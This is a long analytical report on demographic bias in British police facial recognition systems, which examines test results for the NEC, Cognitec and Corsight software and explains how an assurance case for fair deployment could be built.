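When Essex Police chose Corsight, it relied partly on NIST results from July 2022 that the supplier had provided. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists them. NIST set the threshold so that 1 in 1,000 comparisons between different White men gave a false match. At that setting, the rate was 1 in 909 for Black women, about 1 in 1,430 for Black men and 1 in 2,000 for White women.

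Jennings measures bias by subtracting the lowest false match rate from the highest, which gives 6 in 10,000, the smallest gap of any algorithm tested at the time. But subtraction makes almost any two small rates look close, and the rate for Black women was more than twice the rate for White women. The match threshold was also far too loose for a search. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a search against a watchlist of 2,000 would flag about 86% of passers-by. Police need a much stricter threshold, and the gap between groups could be larger or smaller there.

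A benchmark result also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. In late 2025 the Police National Database was still using a 2020 release of Cognitec's software, although the company had updated it several times and NIST had recorded improvements, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

In a staged field trial, recruited people walk past real cameras. The results reflect the effects of glare, hats and crowds, but testers can rarely afford to recruit more than a few hundred people.

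Live monitoring covers millions of faces, but it counts only the errors that set off an alert. The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in a year, and officers dismissed four of them before approaching anyone, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

### The 2023 test of the London and South Wales system

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NeoFace, the NEC software that both forces use. The National Physical Laboratory later reused the street video from this test for Corsight. In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers, mostly hired extras with some police cadets, made about 4,000 walks past the cameras. The watchlist held 178,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women, because a realistic watchlist would have produced too few errors to compare groups.

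The table shows how many volunteers the software falsely matched at least once, using its default settings for detecting faces.

| Threshold | True positive rate | Asian (98 people) | Black (111 people) | White (170 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At 0.56, the software falsely matched one in five Black volunteers and fewer than one in fifty White ones. This difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large (testers usually require a probability below 5%). At 0.60 and above, Mansfield found no significant difference and judged the system "equitable", meaning that outcomes were broadly equal. He advised police to use 0.60 or higher where possible.

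The results at 0.60 are less reassuring than that verdict. After testers adjusted the settings to detect more faces, the true positive rate rose to 89% and seven people had false matches, four of them Asian, three Black and none White. If all three groups had been equally prone to false matches, the chance that none of the seven would be White would have been about 1 in 64. That calculation exaggerates the evidence because it groups Asian and Black volunteers together after the results were known. But the same pattern appears at lower thresholds, where there is more data.

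At a match threshold of 0.60, the software found 91% of Asian, 89% of White and 86% of Black volunteers on the watchlist. It found 83% of Black women, against 90% of everyone else. A gap that large would arise by chance 5.1% of the time, so it narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. The software also found a significantly smaller share of people under 21, but most of them were cadets who came on the busiest day. On that day it found 77% of people shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller people, so taller people may have been blocking the camera's view of shorter ones.

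Mansfield also tested retrospective searches. When the person was in the gallery, they came first in every one of about 4,000 searches. In searches for people who were not in the gallery, 11 Black, 4 Asian and 2 White volunteers had false matches scoring at least 0.56. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a police summary, reports "no demographic performance variation" for retrospective searches, but that is true only for people in the gallery.

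According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, Mansfield told members of parliament that the system showed a bias against Black people at "low and easy thresholds", which he believed police did not use. Big Brother Watch (2023) took the same results to confirm "significant race and sex biases". The figures support the claim about race but not the one about sex, since false matches at a threshold of 0.56 involved 16 women and 17 men.

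London now uses a threshold of 0.64. Its watchlists have grown from under 10,000 faces to about 18,000 since the test, but the test produced no false matches at that threshold, even with a watchlist of 178,000 faces.

### The algorithm behind the Police National Database

In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software used in the Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people outside it. The second set used pictures of 401 of the same volunteers.

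| Group | Found at 0.90 | False positives at 0.85 | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 90.1% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, and 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over. All these differences are statistically significant, except the one between Black and Asian people.

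The software was clearly worse for Black people than for White people, but how much worse is uncertain. Dividing 5.5 by 0.04 gives a ratio of more than a hundred, but the standard error of the White figure is as large as the figure itself, which suggests that one person caused all the errors in that group. A search for a Black woman who had never been in custody returned a false match one time in ten. Most false matches belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so the person wrongly matched was probably another Black woman with an old custody photograph.

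The laboratory did not publish the threshold that police use for the database, so an outsider can't tell which column of the table applies to the police.

### What police did about the threshold

Raising the threshold seems an obvious remedy for the problem shown in the table. But Wilding and Boffey reported that police forces successfully objected to a more accurate version because it gave them fewer potential suspects.

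Their complaint was probably accurate, but a fall in the number of suspects is a poor measure of what police lose. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches, 300 of them for people in the gallery. At the rates the laboratory measured, a threshold of 0.70 would return the right person in about 299 searches and only wrong people in about 228. A threshold of 0.85 would return the right person in about 292 searches and only wrong people in one or two. The number of searches that return a suspect would fall by 44%, but the force would lose only about seven correct matches.

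Police images are often lower quality than the test photographs and get lower scores, so a stricter threshold would lose more correct matches than in this example. A force could measure this loss by rerunning old searches for which it now knows the correct answer. The result would have been a better basis for the decision than the number of names on a list.

After the test became public, the association of police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces in England and Wales, said they knew of no one who had been harmed but attributed this more to luck than to design (APCC, 2025). A few months later, reporters revealed that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city about 100 miles away that he had never visited, because retrospective facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to another person of South Asian heritage.

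The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" and would try it out in early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports tests of Idemia software for the ministry's new matching service. A better algorithm would be a real improvement, since raising the threshold always loses some correct matches, but "no statistically significant bias" is a weaker claim than it seems.

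### Why no errors does not mean no difference

A system that makes no errors in 400 independent trials could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.75%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to inspectors' case files.

Suppose testers run 400 trials for each of two groups and see no false matches in either. One group's true rate might still be 0.01% and the other's 0.7%, seventy times as high.

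A test that produces only a few errors provides little evidence about whether error rates differ between groups. If two equally large groups have the same error rate, each error is equally likely to fall in either group. The chance that five errors all fall in the same group is then 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With six errors, the chance is 3.1%. So if one group has no errors, the other needs at least six for the difference to be significant.

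This makes small tests unlikely to detect real differences between groups. Suppose two groups have true error rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, a fivefold difference. In 400 trials of the group with the higher rate, testers should expect about two errors, and they would see six or more less than 2% of the time. They would need roughly 3,000 trials of each group to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

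They would also need different people each time. In Mansfield's test at a threshold of 0.60, with default settings, ten false alerts came from only six people, and one volunteer's pictures scored above 0.60 against five different strangers. Ten walks by the same person are therefore closer to one trial than to ten. The laboratory handles this soundly by calculating a rate for each volunteer and comparing the averages, but each combination of sex and ethnicity then has about 50 to 90 people.

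The laboratory's rule treats a system as equitable if the difference between groups is not statistically significant, so a system is more likely to pass a small test than a large one. In the 2023 test, the measured gap for Black women was seven percentage points, but the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 14 points. To show equality, a tester should first decide how large a difference would be acceptable, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

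Testers can also find a difference between groups where none exists. A tester who compares many pairs of groups will find a "significant" difference in about one in twenty by chance, and neither Mansfield nor the later reports corrected for this.

### Two studies for Essex Police

Essex Police commissioned independent tests, as the Court of Appeal had asked South Wales Police to do. In an earlier assessment, the Essex force had said it would use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to be fair to all groups, but Biometric Update reports that the figure came from the test of NEC's software, not Corsight's.

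For the Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past the force's cameras in February 2025. At the force's threshold of 55, the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people on the watchlist than people from other groups. According to Jennings, the identification rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for White people. The system also identified men more often than women.

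False matches were very rare, but four of the six actors misidentified were Black, in a sample that was a quarter Black. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If every actor had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would be Black about one time in 27. Six errors are a small sample, but they do not fit the statement in Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

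The National Physical Laboratory then ran Corsight's software on the 2022 video. At a threshold of 55, it found 94% of Black men and 86% of White men on the watchlist, but the laboratory found no significant difference when it compared all six groups of sex and ethnicity together. Comparing only those two groups would have given a significant result, but picking the most extreme pair afterwards exaggerates the difference. More Black volunteers had also come on the day with the best hit rate. Still, the difference was in the same direction in both studies. In the NEC and Cognitec tests, by contrast, Black people were the least likely to be found, so a buyer can't assume that one product's bias resembles another's.

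The software found 89% of people in one study and 51% in the other. The laboratory used summer video and watchlist photographs taken the same day, while the Cambridge team worked in winter with the force's own vans. Those differences may explain some of the gap. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the force's independent ethics advisers told it not to ignore either study and to bring the two teams together to work out why the results differed. The force's published account does not explain the difference.

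Essex Police had stopped using the cameras on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days, and the Cambridge results were another reason for the pause. The force asked Corsight to reduce the bias, and Corsight said it had. Neither study tested the altered software, which the force may now be using.

The Cambridge team suggested a threshold below 55. Paul Taylor, the national police chief scientific adviser, advised against going above 55 or, except in exceptional cases, below 50. He said that lowering the threshold to 51 would find 1.7% more people but was not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms. The 0.23% figure matches the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000 faces. Essex uses about 2,000, so the increase there would be about ninety times smaller, or roughly one extra false alert per 39,000 people. The advice may still be right, because if 20 of every 39,000 people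 who pass are wanted, the lower threshold would find about one more wanted person for every three extra false alerts.

Essex Police kept 55 and resumed live facial recognition in April 2026. Corsight announced 57 arrests and no false matches in 353,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. By the 3/*n* rule, that puts the overall false match rate below about 1 in 118,000, but the rate for any one group can't be bounded without knowing how many people from that group were scanned.

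The earlier live record is harder to interpret because sources disagree on how many faces were scanned. Jennings counts four false alerts among 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments, or about one in 650,000. Essex Police's website lists the same four alerts and 76 deployments but "more than 108,000 faces", which would make the rate about one in 27,000. The larger total is more plausible, because one day in October 2024 accounted for 39,401 faces.

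The laboratory estimated one false alert per 57,000 people for a watchlist of 1,800, which would have meant about 45 false alerts. The actual number may have been lower partly because Essex is mostly White. No White volunteer had a false match at a threshold of 55 in the laboratory's test. Cameras that miss half the people on a watchlist may also capture fewer clear images of everyone else, which would reduce false alerts.

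According to the website, poor watchlist pictures caused all four false alerts. Jennings describes one of the four pictures as "of reasonable quality" and another, a side view of a missing child, as a much larger file than the force recommends. The false match to the child scored 75.46. In the laboratory's test, no false match scored above 61, so a threshold that produced no errors there would not have prevented this one.

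### Equal rates, unequal burdens

Even with perfect data, testers would have to decide which measure should be equal across groups. Suppose 25,000 people from each of two groups pass a camera, including ten wanted people in one group and two in the other. In both groups, the camera finds 90% of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.02% of everyone else.

| | Ten wanted | Two wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 9 | 1.8 |
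| False alerts | 5 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 64% | 26% |

The error rates are equal, but an alert for someone in the second group is far more likely to be wrong. Police could even this out with a stricter threshold for that group, but the error rates would then differ. When one group includes more wanted people than another, no imperfect system can equalise both error rates and the share of alerts that are right.

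Which measure matters depends on who is asking, and a passer-by cares most about the false positive rate. The Cambridge result concerns true positives. Matt Bland, who co-wrote the study, told reporters that an offender who passed the cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black. The harm is less obvious than in a wrongful stop because the person is wanted, but enforcement is still unequal. The disparity also means the cameras are worse at finding missing people from other groups.

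The laboratory's verdict on Corsight at threshold 50 depends on the size of the watchlist. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory judged the software not equitable because the estimated false positive rate for Black women was 0.267%, above the College of Policing's limit of 0.1%. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate was 0.027% and the laboratory judged the software equitable, although the ratio between groups was the same. The second verdict means that false alerts are rare enough for the difference between groups not to matter much, which is a reasonable view but a different claim from saying that the software treats the groups alike.

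None of these measures accounts for where police put the cameras. Suppose a city has a million residents, 200,000 of them Black, and police scan 600,000 faces, half of them Black. If the false positive rate is 1 in 6,000 for everyone, each half produces 50 false alerts. That is 25 for every 100,000 Black residents and about 6 for every 100,000 others. Garbett argues that police in London do use live facial recognition disproportionately against Black people and others from ethnic minorities, a claim that testing the algorithm can neither confirm nor refute.

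The same problem affects retrospective searches through the choice of probe images. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be wrongly returned as the top match, at a threshold of 0.70, if probe images had the same demographic mix as police arrests. Asian men made up 7% of the arrests but 27% of the false matches, while White men made up 69% of the arrests but 29% of the false matches. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias. However, its test gallery held equal numbers from each group, and searches of a real gallery with many more White men would wrongly return more of them.

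The make-up of a watchlist can reverse which of two groups has the higher false positive rate. Mansfield estimated rates for NEC's software at a threshold of 0.58 with two hypothetical watchlists, each based on one police force's arrests. With 10,000 faces typical of London, the rate was 1 in 2,000 for Black women and 1 in 5,800 for White men. With 1,000 faces typical of South Wales, it was below 1 in 100,000 for Black women and 1 in 32,000 for White men. These estimates rest on very few errors. The order changes because people are mostly mistaken for others of their own group, so groups with more faces on the watchlist get more false matches.

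A force could do this calculation before each deployment if it knew the demographic makeup of its watchlist. Essex Police does not routinely record the ethnicity, age or sex of the people on its watchlists, because it chooses those people using crime data and intelligence.

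## How is an assurance case for facial recognition built?

An assurance case is meant to cover both the facial recognition software and how police use it on the street, in one written argument that an outsider can check. Software tests cover only part of this, because whether police wrongly stop people of one ethnic group more often than others also depends on the watchlist, the cameras, the officers who check the alerts, and what the force does when something goes wrong.

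### Reactors, oil platforms and railways

Assurance cases grew out of safety cases, which *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Under a 1965 Act, a British nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, and an adequate safety case is a standard condition of that licence. The offshore oil industry adopted the idea only after the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, which killed 167 people on a North Sea platform. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. This became law in 1992, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (Health and Safety Executive, 1995). New systems in Britain's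 rail and defence industries also need a safety case before approval.

Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, lists what the British schemes have in common. The company that runs the installation writes the case, because it creates the risk and knows the plant best. The case covers management as well as machinery, sets performance standards for everything safety depends on, and draws on what the workers know. An independent regulator then examines the case and can forbid the activity. Once the regulator has accepted the case, it is an offence to run the plant in a way that departs from it.

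Wilkinson describes an operator whose staff, while preparing a safety case for a platform built in the 1970s, noticed long stretches of pressure relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves. The company spent about £6 million on changes. The example is encouraging, but researchers have rarely tested whether safety cases prevent accidents.

### The parts and the notations

In the 1990s, researchers developed two ways to diagram the argument in a safety case. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came from the University of York, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) came from the consultancy Adelard. The two notations use different names for much the same parts.

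| Part | Example | Name in GSN | Name in CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Police do not wrongly stop one ethnic group much more often than another | Goal | Claim |
| Context | This software, this high street, Saturdays in daylight | Context | Usually part of the claim's wording |
| Sub-claim | Officers dismiss false alerts equally well for every group | Goal | Claim |
| Reasoning | If every step is fair enough, the stops will be too | Strategy | Argument |
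| Evidence | Results of a test of the officers | Solution | Evidence |

A GSN diagram looks like a tree, with the main claim in a rectangle at the top. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes its two main kinds of link, one joining a claim to its support and the other joining it to its context. A separate mark shows which parts still need work. CAE has fewer symbols, so it is easier for newcomers to read, but GSN makes it harder to forget the context. A police force could use either, or write the same argument in prose.

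People often leave out the reasoning because it seems obvious. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) gives an example in the style of Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher whose work on everyday arguments influenced both notations. You hear a knock and conclude that a friend is at the door. The knock alone doesn't justify this, but it does if you also know that the friend is due then. Toulmin called this missing step the warrant. With facial recognition, the evidence might be a test that found no significant difference between ethnic groups, and the conclusion that the software treats them alike. The warrant would be that the test was large enough to reveal any difference that matters, but tests are often too small for that.

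A defeater is a reason to doubt either a claim or the support offered for it. If a force's records show that all five people it wrongly stopped were Asian, that is a reason to think the top claim is false. If the vendor has changed the software since the laboratory tested it, the claim may still be true, but the test no longer supports it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the second kind an undercutting defeater. A third notation, Eliminative Argumentation, is built around finding and removing defeaters.

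### From safety to fairness

Burr and Leslie extended the method to ethical goals such as fairness and explainability, and they explain why with the example of a power station that runs safely but still pollutes the air. Their version keeps the tree of claims and adds two requirements. Before building anything, a team asks the people affected, as well as its own engineers, what fairness should mean for this particular project. Once the argument is finished, outsiders must be able to challenge it.

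Burr and Leslie would require the team's top claim to name the system, who will use it and where, and the exact goal, so "The system is fair" is too vague. Their example is an imaginary tool that helps hospital staff decide which patients need attention first. Its top claim is that healthcare professionals' use of the tool in a formal healthcare setting can help advance health equity, and a separate note defines "health equity".

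*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to software that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Some of the sub-claims are that the design team was suitably diverse, that the developers chose appropriate statistical measures of fairness, and that the software explains its predictions in a way people can use. Test results would support some of these, and meeting records would support others. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a reusable template for such arguments and tries it on a hypothetical robot taxi service in a city centre.

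Kaas and colleagues think statistics alone are not enough, partly because people can game them and partly because they depend on how people choose to act. One such choice in facial recognition is where police park the van.

The wider method also carries the danger that a case could have dozens of well-supported claims about meetings, training and consultation but no measurement of whom officers stop, which is what a passer-by would care about. Minutes showing that a diverse group of people discussed the project, for example, are very weak evidence about whom officers will stop.

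The Alan Turing Institute and the University of York have built a free, open-source tool for writing these cases. According to their *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, it guides users through an argument step by step, offers templates, and lets people publish their cases and comment on each other's. The developers acknowledge that a good case may take a lot of time and involve many people. The Alan Turing Institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* demonstrates the tool with two case studies on fairness in health.

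### A case for one town centre

Suppose a police force wants to use live facial recognition in a town's high street. Everything about this force is invented, including the numbers. Its top claim might read:

*On Saturdays in daylight, using the current version of the software at a threshold of 60 and a watchlist of at most 2,000 faces, the force does not wrongly stop people of any ethnic group in the high street at more than twice the rate for any other group.*

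A wrongful stop here means that an officer stops someone because of an alert, but the person is not the one in the watchlist picture. The rate is the number of wrongful stops divided by the number of people from that group who walked past. "Twice" is the force's definition of "materially higher". This limit can't be derived mathematically, and someone could reasonably argue for a stricter one or for a cap on the number of wrongful stops. The force should choose the limit before it sees any results, because afterwards it would be tempted to pick one that the system already meets.

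To break the claim into parts, the force needs to know how a wrongful stop comes about. People are mostly mistaken for others of their own group, so for each group, roughly:

wrongful stop rate ≈ *F* × *W* × *C* × *R*

- *F* is the chance that the software wrongly matches a passer-by to any one watchlist face from the same group, under test conditions.
- *W* is the number of faces from that group on the watchlist.
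- *C* is the effect of street conditions, such as bad light. It equals 1 if they make no difference.
- *R* is the share of false alerts on which officers act.

The comparison between two groups is therefore a product of four ratios. For Black passers-by compared with White ones, suppose the force finds these values:

| Step | Ratio with 600 Black and 1,200 White faces listed | Ratio with 900 of each |
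|---|---|---|
| Algorithm (*F*) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Watchlist (*W*) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cameras (*C*) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Officers (*R*) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrongful stops | 1.98 | 3.96 |

With the first watchlist, the force just meets its limit. With the second, Black passers-by are almost four times as likely as White ones to be wrongly stopped, although the software, cameras and officers are the same. Small differences also multiply. If officers were equally likely to accept a false alert for a Black or a White person, rather than 1.2 times as likely for a Black person, the first ratio would be 1.65.

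Each sub-claim therefore needs its own limit, and the limits have to be set together because the differences can multiply. If the force allowed a twofold difference at each of the four steps, it could meet every sub-claim and still have a sixteenfold difference on the street. It would also have to repeat the calculation for every pair of groups.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Algorithm: at a threshold of 60, the software confuses strangers in one group at most three times as often as in another | An independent test of the same version at the same threshold, with enough different people in each group |
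| Watchlist: it has at most half as many Black faces as White ones | A count before every deployment, plus checks that the pictures are clear and that police still want each person |
| Cameras: street conditions raise false matches for one group at most 1.1 times as much as for another | A trial at the site with volunteers from each group, in the expected light and crowds |
| Officers: they accept false alerts for one group at most 1.2 times as often as for another | A test of the force's own officers on false matches from the same software |
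| Monitoring: if any of these stops being true, the force will notice and stop | Complete logs, crowd counts, a written rule for stopping, and a named officer who must apply it |

A police force shouldn't drop wanted people from its watchlists to meet the watchlist limit. If its watchlists have a different mix of people, it needs software whose performance differs less between groups, or a different assurance case.

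The strongest doubt about the algorithm claim is that the laboratory may have seen too few errors. If no one in any group had a false match, the test cannot show that the ratio is below three. A larger test, with more people in every group and more watchlist faces, would produce enough errors to compare without changing the threshold. The vendor might also update the software soon after the test, so the contract could forbid updates until the laboratory has repeated the test on the new version.

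One objection to the watchlist claim is that the count treats every face as equally likely to cause a false alert. A few faces can cause many of them, as two did in South Wales, and a count by ethnic group would not reveal this. The force could address this by running each new watchlist against photographs of several thousand people known not to be on it. If one picture matched many strangers, the force could replace it or give it a stricter threshold.

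**Attacking the camera claim.** The volunteers may have walked past on a bright morning in June, and the force may now want to use the van late on a December afternoon. Poor light could hide more detail in darker faces than in lighter ones. A second trial near dusk would show whether it does, or the force could measure the light and switch the cameras off when it falls below the lowest level tested. Few volunteers would set off a false alert in either trial, so testers would have to compare all the similarity scores between volunteers and strangers on the watchlist, including the many below the threshold.

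The claim about officers is open to challenge because officers who know they are being tested may look at each pair of faces for longer than they would on a busy street. The force could stage false alerts during real deployments, using volunteers who had agreed to be mistaken for someone else. If officers accept about a fifth of false matches and are equally good with both groups, the force needs roughly 1,500 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio between the groups' rates is below 1.2. That means 50 decisions per group from each of 30 officers, and more if accuracy varies a lot between officers or faces. A force would probably have to collect most of these decisions in a classroom and use a smaller street trial to check that officers behave the same way there.

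One objection to the monitoring claim is that wrongful stops may be too rare for anyone to see a pattern. Suppose there is one a month and two groups pass the cameras in equal numbers. Even if every person wrongly stopped came from the same group, it would take six months for the difference to become statistically significant. The force could pool its records with those of other forces that use the same software. It could also adopt a rule that doesn't depend on statistical significance, such as pausing facial recognition after two wrongful stops in a month until someone has found the cause. The pause in Essex in August 2025 worked in much the same way.

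A critic could accept all five sub-claims and still dispute the step from them to the top claim. Officers might question some people for two minutes and others for thirty, but the top claim covers only the number of stops. Or the force might park its van mainly in districts where many Black people live, which a rate per passer-by would not show. The force could respond by adding a claim about locations, or by admitting that its case covers only what happens once the van has parked. The people who use the high street should decide whether that narrower claim is worth having, which is why Burr and Leslie want them involved before anyone writes the top claim.

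### How doubt adds up

Suppose the force answers these objections well enough to be 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims. Confidence here means how strongly someone believes the claim, and is different from the confidence interval around a test result. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

If the force is 95% confident in each of five claims, it can be only about 77% confident that all five are true. With ten such claims, that falls to 60%. To be 95% confident in all five, the force would need about 99% confidence in each.

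The chance that the top claim is true could be higher than 77%, because the claim could be true for a reason that the force's argument doesn't give. For example, if the software never produced false alerts, it wouldn't matter that officers were worse at dismissing them for one group.

Real claims are rarely independent. The same volunteers may appear in the software test and the camera trial, the same contractor may run both, and every comparison between groups relies on correct records of people's ethnicity. If each of five claims really has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is between 75%, if no two are ever false together, and 95%, if they are always all true or all false. Independent claims would give about 77%, so dependence can lower the chance only slightly but could raise it much more.

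A shared weakness can make all the 95% figures too high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ethnicity records are unreliable, and that if they are, each claim is only 50% likely to be true. The chance that all five claims hold then drops from 77% to about 70%. Checking the records would help more than perfecting the evidence for any single claim, but someone who reviews the five claims one at a time could easily miss this.

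These percentages shouldn't be taken too literally, because nobody has a reliable way to decide whether confidence in a claim about police officers is 95% or 85%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes calculating confidence as very much a research topic. A simpler method is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of defeaters a team has resolved out of the total it has found, such as 4 out of 5. But the score doesn't define how much each resolved defeater should add to confidence, and a team can improve it by finding and resolving many trivial ones.

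*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which is about the most capable general AI systems, sets a stricter rule. If investigators can neither confirm nor refute a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. Under this rule, excellent software tests could not make up for having no evidence about the officers. The rule seems right for a case like this one, where a failure at one step can undo the others.

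The rule is hard to follow, though, because some doubts never go away. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for making these cases more rigorous, would have the people writing a case record each defeater and their response to it in the case itself. Someone must then explicitly accept any remaining doubt. In a police force, a chief officer could sign a statement such as "we have not tested our officers in the street, and we are going ahead anyway". The statement would record who is responsible for accepting that doubt.

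### What police forces publish instead

A limited search found no published assurance case for a facial recognition system in use. Police forces or vendors may have written some and kept them private. British forces publish a good deal about their systems, but in separate documents that serve different purposes. Essex Police, for example, has a policy, operating procedures, a data protection impact assessment, an equality impact assessment and a legal mandate, which sets out its legal grounds for using the cameras.

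Lloyd's *Live Facial Recognition Legal Mandate* covers more than the law. The version the force approved in March 2026 contains much of the raw material for an assurance case.

| Part of an assurance case | What the Essex mandate contains | What an assurance case would add |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The algorithm "maintains equitable performance" at a threshold of 55 | A claim about the people officers stop, with a limit on the difference between groups |
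| Context | Who may go on a watchlist, and how officers should choose locations | The exact software version and the conditions in which it has been tested |
| Evidence | The supplier's account of American tests, and two British studies from 2025 | Tests of the software now in use, and of the officers |
| Reasoning | Separate passages on tests, pictures and officers | An argument that these together make the stops fair |
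| Defeaters | Three false alerts in summer 2025, with a cause and a fix | Other reasons for doubt, and whether anyone has answered them |
| Monitoring | Periodic reviews and a commitment to further testing | The results that would make the force stop |

The missing reasoning matters most where the mandate deals with the false alerts. Lloyd reports that low-quality, pixelated images caused them and that Corsight, the supplier, has since updated its software to block such images. The same part of the mandate relies on the 2025 studies to show that the algorithm is fair. In an assurance case, the update would appear as a defeater to those studies, and someone would have to explain why their results still apply. There may be a good explanation, since a filter that rejects bad pictures need not change how the software compares good ones, but readers have to supply it themselves. The explanation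 for the false alerts also has a defeater, because the force itself says that one of the pictures behind them was of reasonable quality, so a filter might have let it through.

Lloyd calls the officers' review a "fail-safe" because nobody approaches a member of the public until at least one officer has looked at the alert and agreed with it. The mandate cites officers' training and experience in support. It gives no figure for how often officers accept a wrong match, and laboratory studies suggest they could do so quite often. Calling the review fail-safe would require showing what happens when it fails.

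Older evidence has a similar problem. Burr and Leslie borrow from law the idea that evidence must be relevant to the claim it supports. The 2022 American benchmark used a much looser threshold, so it has little bearing on what happens at a threshold of 55.

The mandate's title page names the force as "South Wales Police (EP)", which suggests that Essex adapted another force's document. This sensibly saves work on legal points that are the same everywhere. Burr and Leslie also favour reusable templates, but warn that a pattern from one setting may not suit another.

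A legal mandate is not meant to be an engineering argument, but a resident who wanted to know why Essex Police thinks its cameras are fair would have to piece the argument together from five documents and guess which doubts the force had considered. Burr and Leslie argue that showing the structure of an argument makes a weak one harder to hide. This is part of their reply to the worry that companies will use ethical assurance as public relations, and it works only if the force publishes its assurance case.

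### Bringing in an outsider

The Essex force also assesses itself, a problem that rewriting its documents would not fix. It commissioned outside tests and took advice from an ethics committee, but no outsider has to accept its overall argument before it deploys the van.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a process for outside assessors and tests it on two systems. The assessor first identifies and interviews the people responsible for each stage of a system's life. After collecting data, code and documents, the assessor grades the process and its outcomes at each stage on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings, the lowest of which means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge.

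This differs from an assurance case because it produces grades and recommendations instead of an argument for a particular claim. A facial recognition system could get a good rating without anyone having decided how large a difference between ethnic groups is too large. But the interviews could be a good way to find defeaters. In a trial at a large private company, Kim and colleagues learned from four employees that the business had pushed for a document-tagging tool mainly to show that it was doing something with AI. The intended users had not been properly consulted, and the company never deployed the tool. A table of error rates would not show these problems. A similar interview might reveal that a police force's officers had stopped reading the confidence warnings, or that no one remembered who chose the threshold.

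In the second trial, the assessors interviewed seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. Three teams had worked on it, and one user found it hard to answer questions about decisions made long before. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors should start early, while the people who made the decisions are still there. For a police force, that means starting before it signs a contract.

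There is still little evidence that this process works. The researchers ran both trials themselves, and the six experts they consulted judged the process after a ten-minute presentation. Neither trial collected information on outcomes, such as the systems' data or measured performance, although assessing outcomes was one of the main aims of the design. The researchers note that outsiders often struggle to get such information unless a law requires it.

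One of the experts could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Offshore oil companies had no choice, because the regulator could forbid them to operate without an acceptable safety case. No British regulator has to approve a police force's case for facial recognition before the force uses the technology. The oversight body that ministers have promised could do this only if Parliament gives it the power to demand a case and reject a bad one.

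## Does following the process make a system safer or fairer?

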